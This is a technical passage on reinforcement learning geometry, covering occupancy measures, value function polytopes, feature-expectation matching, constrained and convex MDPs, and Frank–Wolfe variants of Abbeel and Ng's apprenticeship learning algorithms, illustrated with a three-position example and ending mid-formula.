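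### Averaging probabilities is not averaging points

The return is linear in a policy's point, and the point is linear in the occupancy measure. However, the point is not linear in the policy's action probabilities. Take an agent that moves at once from position 0 to 1 and then stays at 1 with probability q at each step:

| Probability q of staying | Point | Fraction of the way from C to B |
|---|---|---|
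| 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| 1/2 | (2/3, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | (3/4, 1/4) | 1/2 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

With q = 1/2, the action probabilities are halfway between those of B and C, but the first coordinate is 2/3. Tossing a coin once at the start to choose between B and C would give 3/4. The first value is lower because the agent tosses a new coin at every step and never returns to position 1 after its first "move".

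The point still travels along the straight side of the triangle, but at an uneven speed. Müller and Montúfar give a formula for the fraction travelled when two policies differ in only one state. It is q times the discounted visits to that state under the blended policy, divided by the discounted visits under the policy at q = 1. With q = 1/2, the agent makes 2/3 of a discounted visit to position 1, compared with 1 for B, so the fraction is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

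If the policies differ in two or more states, the path can also bend. Suppose the agent stays with probability λ at both position 0 and position 1. Its policy is C at λ = 0 and A at λ = 1. At λ = 1/2, its point is (4/9, 2/9), well below the straight line between the points for A and C.

Algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly therefore face a nonlinear objective, even though the return is linear in the feature expectations. When the agent can observe the state, they need not get stuck at a suboptimal policy because, according to Müller and Montúfar, every policy is connected to an optimal one by a path along which the return never falls.

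### The set of value functions

*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues, 2019) also maps policies to points in a polytope, but its space has one dimension per state instead of one per feature. The paper fixes one reward and records a policy's value, meaning its expected return, from each possible starting state. It proves that the values of all stationary policies form a polytope only in a broader sense, a finite union of convex polytopes, which can have dents and cross itself.

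The three-position example already has this problem when w = (1, −2), so that position 1 is good and position 2 is bad. The value at position 2 is always −4, which leaves two values to plot:

| Action at 0, action at 1 | Value from 0 | Value from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 0 | 2 |
| move, stay | 1 | 2 |
| stay, move | 0 | −1 |
| move, move | −1/2 | −1 |

The agent earns nothing at position 0 and can leave it only for position 1, so the value from 0 lies between 0 and half the value from 1. The set consists of two triangles that touch only at (0, 0). The average of the first and last rows, (−1/4, 1/2), lies outside the set. Dadashi and colleagues also found that a corner of this set need not belong to a deterministic policy. The point (0, 0) is an example, because only policies that stay at position 1 with probability 1/2 have those values.

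A coin toss between the policies in the first and last rows would give the values (−1/4, 1/2), but no single stationary policy matches it from both starting positions. For an agent that starts at 0, the formula based on shares of visits gives a policy that always moves at position 1, but for an agent that starts at 1, it gives one that stays there with probability 2/3. The set of feature expectations avoids this conflict because it fixes the distribution of starting states.

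Dadashi and colleagues' "line theorem" states that if policies differ in only one state, their values lie on a single line segment, and one end of the segment is at least as good as the other from every state.

### When the agent can't see the state

This assumes the agent observes its state. If it doesn't, and has no memory, the attainable set can have curved sides and may not even be convex.

If the agent in the example is blind, it has to use the same probability λ of staying at every position (at position 2, an attempt to move does nothing). Its attainable points are exactly the bent path from C to A described above. B is not among them, because to reach B the agent must move at position 0 and stay at position 1. The midpoint between A and C, (1/4, 1/4), is missing too, so the set is not convex. The agent could reach the midpoint by tossing a coin at the start to choose between A and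 C, but it would have to remember the result. A blind agent with a clock could do everything a sighted one can, since in this example the time and its own past moves determine where it is.

Müller and Montúfar show where the straight lines go wrong. A blind agent must choose "stay" in the same proportion at positions 0 and 1, which means that

x(0, stay) × x(1, move) = x(0, move) × x(1, stay)

This equation contains products of unknowns, so it is no longer linear. Memoryless policies in general lead to polynomial conditions of this kind, with a degree that depends on how many states the agent can confuse with one another.

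The best memoryless policy may therefore have to be random. With w = (1, −1), a blind agent gets a return of 0 if it always stays or always moves. If it stays with probability 2/3, it gets 1/4, the most it can achieve. A sighted agent would follow B and get 1.

Gradual improvement can also get stuck. With w = (−1, 2), always staying returns 0 and always moving returns 1/2. But if a blind agent that always stays starts moving with probability 0.1, its return falls to about −0.13, because it spends too long at position 1. A sighted agent could first switch to moving at position 1, which doesn't change its return while it stays at position 0, and then start leaving position 0.

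### Infinite problems and long-run averages

With infinitely many states or actions, the attainable set is still convex because policies can still be mixed, but it can have infinitely many corners. Suppose the agent's first action takes it to any point it chooses on a circle, where it stays, and the two features are the agent's coordinates. Mixtures fill in the whole disc, and every point on the circle is a corner.

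The flow equations also extend to continuous spaces. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, write them as one linear equation for a measure over states and actions. The resulting linear program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints, so they have to approximate it before a computer can solve it.

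Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, study undiscounted totals, where some policies make infinitely many visits. They prove that every finite occupancy measure that is not an average of others still comes from a deterministic stationary policy. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that mixing is unnecessary in infinite problems where no single state ever has positive probability, because deterministic policies alone already produce a convex set. The agent can use the exact state in place of a coin flip. For example, if the state included a random decimal between 0 and 1, drawn for each run, the agent could follow B when the decimal was below 1/2 and C otherwise.

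When long-run averages per step replace discounted totals, stationary policies may not reach every attainable point, even in a finite problem. Luo and Pappas prove that the attainable set is still a convex polytope and that stationary policies still reach all of it if each stationary policy eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. The three-position example violates this condition because an agent can settle at any of the three positions. A stationary policy that always stays at 0 averages (0, 0), and one that leaves 0 but always stays at 1 averages (1, 0). Every other stationary policy eventually reaches position 2 and averages (0, 1), even if it stays at position 1 with probability 0.99. Stationary policies therefore reach only these three points, and reaching the rest of the triangle between them requires a mixed policy or one with memory.

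## How maximising reward becomes minimising a distance

For a linear reward, maximising the return amounts to minimising a distance in the space of feature expectations. If we know the weights w, we can minimise the distance from a policy's point to a certain plane, or to a point far away in the direction of w. If we don't know w but can watch an expert, we can minimise the distance to the expert's point μE instead, because a policy whose point is close to μE has a return close to the expert's for every w of limited size.

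The proofs use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |a·b| ≤ ‖a‖‖b‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a (the square root of the sum of its squared components). The two sides are equal when a and b point in the same direction or in opposite directions.

### Known weights: distance to a plane

For a nonzero w, let V be the highest return any policy achieves under w. The equation w·x = V describes a plane at right angles to w (a line when n = 2). No attainable point lies beyond this plane, because its return would exceed V, and the attainable points on the plane are exactly those of the optimal policies. Such a plane is called a supporting hyperplane of the attainable set, with normal w.

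For any policy π and any point x on the plane,

w·(x − μ(π)) = V − w·μ(π) = regret of π

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the regret is at most ‖w‖ times the distance from μ(π) to x, so every point on the plane is at least regret/‖w‖ away. A straight line from μ(π) in the direction of w reaches the plane after exactly this length. Therefore

distance from μ(π) to the plane = regret / ‖w‖

Since ‖w‖ is the same for every policy, ranking policies by this distance is the same as ranking them by return.

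With w = (1, 0.5), policies A, B and C return 0, 1 and 0.75, so B is optimal. With two features, the plane is a line, μ₁ + 0.5μ₂ = 1, which passes through B. Policy C has a regret of 0.25, and its distance from the line is 0.25/‖w‖ = 0.25/√1.25, or about 0.224. With w = (10, 5), the regret would be 2.5, but the distance would still be about 0.224.

Ranking by distance to B would give the wrong order. C is 0.707 from B and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that flips a coin at the start to choose between A and B is at the point (1/2, 0), which is closer to B, at a distance of 0.5, but its regret is 0.5, twice that of C.

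### Known weights: distance to a faraway point

A single point can replace the plane if it is far enough away. Multiply w by a positive number t and look for the attainable point nearest to tw. The squared distance expands to

‖μ − tw‖² = ‖μ‖² − 2t w·μ + t²‖w‖²

The last term is the same for every policy. Dividing the other two by −2t shows that the nearest point is the one that maximises

w·μ − ‖μ‖²/(2t)

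This is the return minus a penalty on long vectors, and the penalty shrinks as t grows. If μ* is an optimal point, the regret of the nearest point is at most ‖μ*‖²/(2t).

For w = (1, 0.5), the nearest point moves as follows:

| t | Target tw | Nearest attainable point | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.625 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.875 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) | (0.875, 0.125) | 0.9375 |
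| 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 0), policy B | 1 |
| 10 | (10, 5) | (1, 0), policy B | 1 |

At t = 0.5 the target is inside the triangle, so an agent can match it exactly and still be far from optimal. At t = 1 the nearest point is an equal mixture of B and C, and from t = 2 onwards it is B.

When the attainable set is a polytope, some finite t is always enough. A point v in a convex set is the nearest one to a target z exactly when (z − v)·(x − v) ≤ 0 for every x in the set, which means that no move within the set starts off towards z. Setting z = tw and letting v be the optimal point, this becomes

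t × (regret of x) ≥ v·(v − x)

Both sides change linearly with x, so we only need to check the corners. For v = B, corner A requires t ≥ 1, and corner C requires 0.25t ≥ 0.5, or t ≥ 2. The required t can be very large when another corner is almost as good as the best one. If the attainable set has a curved boundary, there may be no t that is large enough, although the regret still tends to zero as t grows.

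In a tie, only the penalty separates the optimal points, so for large t the point nearest to tw is the optimal point closest to the origin. With w = (1, 1), every point on the side from B to C returns 1, and the nearest point to tw is C, which is 0.707 from the origin, while B is 1 away. This preference for C has nothing to do with the reward. If we add 1/2 to φ₂ in every state, every policy's second total and return rise by 1, but B becomes the tied point closest to the origin. The distance to the plane doesn't have this problem, because it is zero for all the tied points.

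### Unknown weights: distance to the expert

An observer who doesn't know w can't locate the plane or the faraway point. Abbeel and Ng instead bound the gap between the learner's return and the expert's for all weights at once:

|w·μ(π) − w·μE| = |w·(μ(π) − μE)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μE‖

The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so ‖w‖ ≤ 1. If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its return is therefore within ε of the expert's for any such w. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still uses this bound to justify matching the expert's feature expectations instead of trying to recover the true weights.

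The bound holds even if the expert isn't optimal. It limits how much better the learner can do than the expert, as well as how much worse, so a learner that closely matches a mediocre expert's feature expectations will also be mediocre.

No better bound is possible without more information about w. Let d = μ(π) − μE. If d is not zero, the weight vector w = −d/‖d‖ has length 1 and gives w·d = −‖d‖, so the learner falls short of the expert by the full distance between the two points. The largest shortfall over all weight vectors of length at most 1 is therefore exactly this distance, as Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) also derive in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*.

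Suppose the expert flips a coin between B and C, so μE = (0.75, 0.25), and the learner follows B. The difference is (0.25, −0.25) and the distance is 0.354. With w = (1, 0.5), the learner's return is 1, higher than the expert's 0.875. The worst weights of length 1 are about (−0.707, 0.707), which give the learner a return of −0.707 and the expert −0.354.

In their 2020 paper on apprenticeship learning, the task of acting at least as well as an expert under an unknown reward, Zahavy and colleagues start from a max-min problem:

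maximise over mixed policies ψ the minimum over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μE ]

By the argument above, the minimum for a given ψ is −‖μ(ψ) − μE‖, so maximising it over ψ means minimising the distance between μ(ψ) and μE. Since mixed policies reach every point of the attainable polytope, the optimal μ(ψ) is the projection of μE onto the polytope, which is the point in it nearest to μE. This point is unique because the polytope is convex, although many policies may share it.

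μE is in the polytope, so if the observer knows it exactly, the projection is μE itself. An estimate of μE may lie outside the polytope. When transitions are random, for example, a few lucky runs can average to totals that no policy achieves in expectation. This can't happen with complete recordings in the three-position example, where every run follows an attainable path. But a faulty sensor could give an estimate of (1, 0.5). The nearest attainable point is then (0.75, 0.25), as in the table for t = 1, at a distance of 0.354.

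By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the minimisation over w comes first. The problem is then to find the weights under which the best policy beats the expert by the smallest margin. For the faulty estimate (1, 0.5), the solution is w = (0.707, 0.707). The best attainable return is 0.707 and the estimate's is 1.061, so the difference is −0.354, the same distance with a minus sign. When μE is attainable, the value is zero and w = (0, 0) is a solution, so we may learn nothing about the reward even from a perfect match.

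### The allowed weights determine the distance

The distance in this argument is Euclidean only because w could be any vector of length at most 1. Other limits on w give other distances. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, then

w·d ≤ |w₁||d₁| + … + |wₙ||dₙ| ≤ the largest |dᵢ|

The worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the largest gap. If each weight can instead lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the worst case is the sum of all the gaps. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that each norm, or way of measuring distance, corresponds to a unit ball of allowed weights in another norm, called its dual.

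| Allowed weights | Distance | B from (0.75, 0.25) | Attainable points nearest to (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at most 1 | Euclidean | 0.354 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | Largest coordinate gap | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Each between −1 and 1 | Sum of coordinate gaps | 0.5 | The whole side from B to C |

The last row shows that the nearest point is not always unique when the distance isn't Euclidean. (If the weights must also be nonnegative, the gap becomes one-sided, because a surplus of a feature never hurts.)

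Abbeel and Ng's theory limits the sum of the absolute weights, so their guarantee only requires the largest gap in any one feature expectation to be small. Their algorithm uses Euclidean distance, which is stricter because it can be up to √n times the largest gap, or about 3.9 times for the 15 features of their driving simulator.

### Changing the units of a feature

If we multiply φ₂ by a positive number s, as when switching from metres to centimetres, and divide w₂ by s, every reward stays the same. The returns, regrets and optimal policies are therefore unchanged, but the distances between points change.

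An exact match is still exact in any units, since every gap is zero. When no exact match exists, the new units can change which point is nearest. For the faulty estimate (1, 0.5), the nearest point is a mixture that chooses C with probability s²/(1 + s²) and B otherwise:

| Factor s on φ₂ | Probability of C | Nearest point, in the original units | Return, original w = (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
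| 1/2 | 20% | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.875 |
| 2 | 80% | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 |

The choice of units is therefore an assumption about which weights are plausible. If s = 2 and the new weights have length at most 1, the weight on the original φ₂ can be as large as 2. The units also affect when a learner with tolerance ε stops, since a point may be within ε in one set of units but not in another.

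Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, object that Abbeel and Ng's approach needs the correct scale of every feature, which they consider unrealistic. They instead adjust the reward until the resulting policy's action probabilities are close to the expert's. They use natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights. With very small steps, the sequence of policies is then the same whatever the features' units. The disadvantage is that the observer has to see the expert's actions.

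### When no fixed reward leads to the target

If the target lies inside the attainable set, maximising a fixed reward can't replace minimising the distance to it. An expert who chooses A, B or C with probability 1/3 each has μE = (1/2, 1/6). For any nonzero w, a short step from this point in the direction of w stays inside the triangle and raises the return, so the point is not optimal.

A target on the boundary is only slightly easier to match. The point (0.75, 0.25) is optimal for w = (1, 1), but so are B and C. An algorithm that looks for a deterministic optimal policy will return B or C, each of which is 0.354 away from the target.

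*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* studies a more general problem, the convex MDP, where the agent minimises a convex function f of the occupancy measure. A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points is never higher than the same mixture of its values at those points. The distance to μE is an example, because feature totals are linear in the occupancy measure. Another is the negative entropy of the visits, which is lowest when the agent spreads its visits as evenly as possible. The paper proves that in some convex MDPs, no fixed reward on states and actions has exactly the minimisers of f as its optimal policies, because every minimiser has to randomise and any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy.

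A sequence of changing rewards can solve the problem. Any convex function that meets a mild continuity condition is the maximum of a family of linear functions, which for the distance is the formula

‖μ − μE‖ = the maximum over ‖λ‖ ≤ 1 of λ·(μ − μE)

Minimising f thus becomes a game in which a "cost player" chooses λ and a "policy player" chooses the policy. Once λ is fixed, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward weights −λ. The game runs in rounds:

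1. The cost player chooses λ based on the average of the policies so far, for example by taking the gradient of f at that average.
2. The policy player finds a good policy for the weights −λ.
3. The new policy joins the average.

For half the squared distance to μE, the gradient at the average point m is m − μE, so the reward weights are μE − m. A feature has a positive weight when the average so far contains too little of it and a negative weight when it contains too much. For the target (1/2, 1/6), starting from A:

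| Round | Reward weights | Policy | Average so far | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (arbitrary start) | A | (0, 0) | 0.527 |
| 2 | (1/2, 1/6) | B | (1/2, 0) | 0.167 |
| 3 | (0, 1/6) | C | (1/2, 1/6) | 0 |

None of the three policies is closer to the target than 0.333, but their average hits it exactly.

Three rounds are enough here because the target happens to be an equal mixture. If the target is (0.75, 0.25), A should have no share, but it still has a share of 1/k after k rounds. If ties go to C, the distance after 101 rounds is 0.008. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm uses the same reward weights but a better rule for choosing the shares.

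Zahavy and colleagues (2021) showed that after K rounds, the value of f at the average occupancy is within a constant times 1/√K of the minimum, if both players learn well enough. The guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which may be far from the target. The policy player doesn't have to solve each problem completely. One version makes a single update per round, and its bound on the number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for a version that solves each problem approximately. This comparison leaves out the work of estimating the average occupancy from samples, an estimate the cost player needs.

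*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) connects this game to a game played by a large population, where each agent's reward depends on how the population is distributed over states and actions. In the example, if the population splits equally between A, B and C, the weights μE − m are zero, so no agent gains by switching.

The same approach covers many other goals. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2026) treats reward maximisation, safe exploration and intrinsic motivation (rewards an agent generates for itself, for instance for trying something new) as one optimisation problem over the behaviour an environment allows.

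### From a target point to a target set

Often any point in some region would do. A designer might want at least a certain total of one feature and at most a certain total of another, without caring about the exact values. The distance from a point x to a closed convex set T is the distance to the nearest point of T, and it too is a maximum over weights:

distance from x to T = the maximum over ‖λ‖ ≤ 1 of [ λ·x − (the highest value of λ·y for y in T) ]

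If T is the single point μE, the distance to T is the distance to the expert's feature expectations. If T is the set of all x with w·x ≥ V, where V is the highest attainable return, the distance to T is the distance to the plane w·x = V, which equals the regret divided by ‖w‖.

Suppose we want the agent in the example to have a first total of at least 0.8 and a second of at least 0.4. No policy can do this, because the two totals never add up to more than 1. The closest the agent can get is (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.141 from the target set. It reaches this point by choosing B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. Always choosing B would leave it 0.4 from the set, and always choosing C would leave it 0.3 away.

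Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, study target sets for long-run averages. They build on Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability, which concerns games with vector payoffs, and they allow other agents to interfere in unpredictable ways. Their learner follows a simple steering rule:

1. Each time the environment returns to a fixed reference state, compute the average feature vector so far.
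2. If the average is outside the target set, find the nearest point of the set and the direction towards it.
3. Until the next return, follow a policy that is good for the reward with this direction as its weights.

They illustrate the rule with a simulated greenhouse, where the target is a region of acceptable temperatures and humidities. Learning a separate policy for every direction would be impossible, so the learner uses a finite grid of directions and aims for a slightly enlarged target. Their bound on the grid's size grows exponentially with the number of features, but nine directions were enough in the greenhouse. The simulation treated the weather as an opponent, and no stationary policy could guarantee reaching the target against it. Without an opponent, a stationary policy would be enough, as long as the agent keeps returning to the reference state.

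A designer can also use target sets to maximise a reward subject to limits. The designer asks for an average reward of at least r, with the other averages within their limits, and raises r until the target set can no longer be reached. Mannor and Shimkin tried this on a queue that holds up to nine messages, with a reward of half the number of free places and a limit on the average service rate. When they lowered the limit from 0.75 to 0.65 and then to 0.55, the estimated maximum reward fell from 4.02 to 3.92 and then to 3.45.

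Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, solve the problem for discounted totals, without an opponent. They first consider convex cones, which are convex sets that contain every nonnegative multiple of their points. The distance from x to a cone is the maximum of λ·x over the vectors λ of length at most 1 that satisfy λ·y ≤ 0 for every y in the cone. The learner alternates between adjusting λ by gradient steps and running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with weights −λ. After T rounds, the mixture of all its policies is as close to the cone as possible, up to an error proportional to 1/√T plus the errors of the learning algorithm and of the estimated totals. To handle other bounded convex sets, they add a feature with the same total for every policy and build a cone through the resulting set. If that total is large enough,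 the distance barely changes.

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested the method on a small grid in which a simulated Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2 and the return at least −0.17. The method met both constraints after about 8,000 steps in the environment, about as many as an existing method for safety constraints needed. They then added a diversity constraint, which required the rover's distribution of visits to be within a Euclidean distance of 0.12 of a uniform distribution over part of the grid. The existing method can't impose a constraint like this, because it accepts only upper or lower limits on individual totals.

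*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also covers cases where no policy reaches the target set. It requires only that the learner's distance to the set be within ε of the smallest possible. *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models with rewards learned from people's judgements. Here, each coordinate is the average score under a different reward. The gap between the scores so far and the nearest point of the target set determines how to weight the rewards in the next round.

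## Algorithms that move a policy towards the expert's point

Once we know the expert's point μE, we still have to find a policy or mixture of policies that reaches it. The attainable set usually has too many corners to list, so Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithms find them one at a time. In each round, they set the reward weights to the gap between μE and the current point, use an ordinary reinforcement learning solver to find the best policy for that reward, and use that policy to move the current point closer to μE.

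### One loop, two versions

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms with the same loop:

1. Pick any policy π₀ and compute its point.
2. Use the points found so far to choose reward weights w, and compute t, the remaining distance to μE.
3. If t is at most the tolerance ε, stop.
4. Run an RL solver on the reward w·φ to get an optimal policy for it.
5. Compute the new policy's point, or estimate it from simulated runs, then add the policy to the list and return to step 2.

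Only step 2 differs. The max-margin version solves this problem:

maximise t subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and w·μE ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every policy πⱼ on the list

The solution is the reward under which the expert beats every listed policy by the widest margin. The limit on the length of w is necessary because doubling w would otherwise double the margin. This limit involves squares, so the problem is not a linear program, but standard solvers for quadratic programs can handle it. (A quadratic program minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints.)

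Software for support vector machines can also find w. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of points with the plane that leaves the widest gap between them. If one group contains only μE and the other contains the listed policies' points, that plane is at right angles to w.

By the minimax argument from the previous section, the largest margin t is the distance from μE to the nearest mixture of the listed policies. The weight vector w points from that mixture towards μE.

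The projection version doesn't need a quadratic program. It keeps a single current point m, which starts at μ(π₀). When the solver returns a policy with point p, the algorithm drops a perpendicular from μE onto the line through m and p, and the foot of the perpendicular becomes the new m:

λ = (p − m)·(μE − m) / ‖p − m‖²

new m = m + λ(p − m)

It then sets w = μE − m and t = ‖w‖. The new m is also the point of a mixed policy, which follows the newest policy with probability λ and the previous mixture otherwise.

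Both versions therefore call the solver with weights in the direction from the current point to μE. The max-margin version scales the weights to length 1, which doesn't change the optimal policy. Its current point is the mixture of all policies found so far that is closest to μE, while the projection version only mixes its previous point with the newest policy.

When the loop stops, for every w of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list has a return no more than ε below the expert's. That policy depends on w, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person test the policies and pick one. Alternatively, a second quadratic program can find the mixture of listed policies closest to μE. The mixture's return is within ε of the expert's for every such w, by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the previous section. Neither option requires the algorithm to find the expert's true weights.

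### A run on the three positions

Suppose the expert flips a fair coin between B and C, so μE = (0.75, 0.25), and the learner starts with A. The projection version proceeds as follows:

| Solver call | Weights w | Best policy | λ | New point m | Distance to μE | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A | – | (0, 0) | 0.791 | 100% |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | B | 0.75 | (0.75, 0) | 0.25 | 25% |
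| 2 | (0, 0.25) | C | 0.4 | (0.65, 0.2) | 0.112 | 15% |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.05) | B | 0.154 | (0.704, 0.169) | 0.093 | 12.7% |
| 4 | (0.046, 0.081) | C | 0.115 | (0.680, 0.207) | 0.082 | 11.2% |

The max-margin version gets the same policies from its first two calls. Its list then contains A, B and C, whose mixtures fill the triangle, so the next margin is zero and the loop stops. The final quadratic program assigns weight one half to each of B and C and zero to A, and this mixture matches the expert exactly.

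The projection version has also found all three policies after two calls, and its later calls only adjust the shares. Running the final quadratic program on those policies after the second call would also give an exact match, so this step is worth including even in the projection version.

### Why the point zigzags

The projection version is slow here because it cannot remove policy A from the mixture. The target lies on the side from B to C, so A should have zero weight, but the algorithm can only move the point towards B or C. Near that side, both moves are almost parallel to it, so the point moves back and forth past the target and approaches the side only slowly.

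Each call multiplies A's share by 1 − λ, and λ gets smaller as the point nears the side. For large k, λ is about 1/(2k) at call k, so A's share shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The distance to the target is about 0.18/√k. After 100 calls it is still 0.018, and reaching 0.01 takes about 310 calls.

The rule for λ gives the largest possible improvement in a single step, but it isn't the best choice in the long run. The game in the previous section gave equal shares to all the policies it found, and its distance after 101 rounds was 0.008, less than half that of the projection version. Equal shares do worse at first, with a distance of 0.264 after two solver calls against 0.112 for the projection version, but they do better after about 20 calls because A's share falls as 1/k.

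### The Frank–Wolfe method

In 2020, Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection version is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, which dates from 1956. The method minimises a smooth convex function f over a convex set. At the current point x, it replaces f with its linear approximation, finds the point y of the set where this approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way from x to y.

For feature matching, f(x) = ½‖x − μE‖² and its gradient is x − μE. Minimising the linear approximation means finding the attainable y that maximises (μE − x)·y. This is the return under the weights w = μE − x, so an RL solver can find y. The formula for λ then gives the point on the line from x to y where f is lowest.

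Many other methods for constrained problems take a step and then project the result back onto the set. Projecting directly onto the attainable set would require knowing all its corners. Frank–Wolfe needs no projection, so Zahavy and colleagues find it ironic that Abbeel and Ng called their version of it the projection method.

The connection also helps with stopping when μE is only an estimate. For the faulty estimate (1, 0.5) from the previous section, the algorithm moves from A to B and then to (0.75, 0.25), the nearest attainable point. But the remaining distance is 0.354, so with a smaller tolerance the test t ≤ ε would never stop the loop. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, use a different quantity, the Frank–Wolfe gap. Here it is the best policy's return under w minus the current mixture's return. It is never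 smaller than f's excess over its minimum, so a small gap shows that little improvement is possible. At (0.75, 0.25), w is (0.25, 0.25), the best return and the mixture's return are both 0.25, and the gap is zero. (With an unattainable estimate, λ also has to be capped at 1 so that the result is still a mixture.)

### How many rounds it takes

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most a constant times

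n/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(n/((1−γ)ε))

rounds. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm by applying the standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe. Abbeel and Ng's own geometric argument also gives the better bound if one keeps track of the distance in each round.

Let d be the distance from the current point m to an attainable μE, and let D be the diameter of the attainable set. The new policy is optimal for the weights μE − m, so its point p lies at least as far in that direction as μE does. The sideways offset of p from the line through m and μE is at most D. The line from m to p therefore makes an angle with the line to μE whose squared sine is at most D²/(D² + d²). The new distance d′ is d times this sine, so

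d′² ≤ d²D²/(D² + d²), which is the same as 1/d′² ≥ 1/d² + 1/D²

Each round adds at least 1/D² to the inverse squared distance. After T rounds the distance is at most D/√T, so D²/ε² rounds are enough to reach distance ε. Since D is at most √n/(1−γ), this is no more than n/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds. Abbeel and Ng's bound has an extra logarithm because they apply the smallest guaranteed reduction, the one at distance ε, to every round. The max-margin version also needs at most D²/ε² rounds, because it gets at least as close in each round as a single projection step would.

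In the three-position example, D = 1, so the bound on the distance after 100 rounds is 0.1, while the actual distance is 0.018. The bound's constant is loose, but Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi cite results from the late 1960s showing that, under mild conditions, Frank–Wolfe can't converge at a rate essentially better than 1/√T when the solution lies on a face of the polytope.

If μE lies inside the polytope, at some distance from every side, convergence is much faster, and each round cuts the remaining distance to μE by at least a fixed percentage. However, μE can't be inside if the expert is optimal for some nonzero reward on the features, except in the degenerate case where every attainable policy is optimal for that reward. An estimate of such an expert's point may fall just inside or just outside, and the learner has no way to determine which. Zahavy and colleagues considered moving the target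 slightly inwards, for instance by mixing the expert's totals with those of a random policy, but this doesn't guarantee that an estimated target ends up inside, so they changed the algorithm instead.

### Away steps

In 1970, Wolfe proposed the away step, which directly reduces the share of a bad point. It moves the current point m away from one policy's point in the mixture, which lowers that policy's share and raises the shares of the others in proportion. Wolfe's original version did not always converge, and Guélat and Marcotte corrected it in 1986.

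Each round compares two possible gains for the weights w = μE − m:

- moving towards the best policy, with point p, gains w·(p − m) per unit step;
- moving away from the worst policy in the mixture, with point q, gains w·(m − q) per unit step.

The algorithm chooses the direction with the larger gain and then finds the best step length. The step must not make any share negative, so the algorithm must keep a record of the policies in the mixture and their shares.

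At (0.65, 0.2) in the example, w is (0.1, 0.05). Moving towards B gains 0.025, while moving away from A gains 0.075, so the algorithm moves away from A. The best step length is 0.162, just under the limit of 0.176 at which A's share would reach zero. The new point is (0.755, 0.232), 0.018 from the expert's, and A's share has fallen from 15% to 1.2%. The ordinary projection version takes about 90 solver calls to get this close. The next two rounds, a step towards C and another away from A, reduce the distance to 0.008 and then 0.0035.

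An away step still requires a solver call, because the algorithm needs the best policy to compare the gains. Finding the worst policy takes little compute, since it only involves the points already on the list.

Sometimes an away step reaches the limit and removes a policy from the mixture. These "drop steps" may make little progress, but the book *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) explains why they aren't a serious problem. Only steps towards a policy can add one to the mixture, and they add at most one at a time, so at most half of all steps are drop steps.

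Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi also analyse a pairwise step, which moves probability directly from the worst policy to the best. In the example, this would move 10 percentage points from A to B and leave a distance of 0.05. They found that pairwise steps often do better than away steps in practice. However, the guarantee for pairwise steps is much weaker, because the number of unproductive swaps it allows grows with the factorial of the number of corners.

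The max-margin version is essentially the "fully corrective" variant of Frank-Wolfe, which optimises over all the points found so far before calling the solver again. It needs no away steps because the quadratic program can set any point's weight to zero.

### The linear rate and the shape of the polytope

With away steps, the algorithm converges at what optimisation researchers call a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence. Zahavy and colleagues state the result for feature matching as

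f after T rounds ≤ (initial f) × exp(−ρT), with ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(8n)

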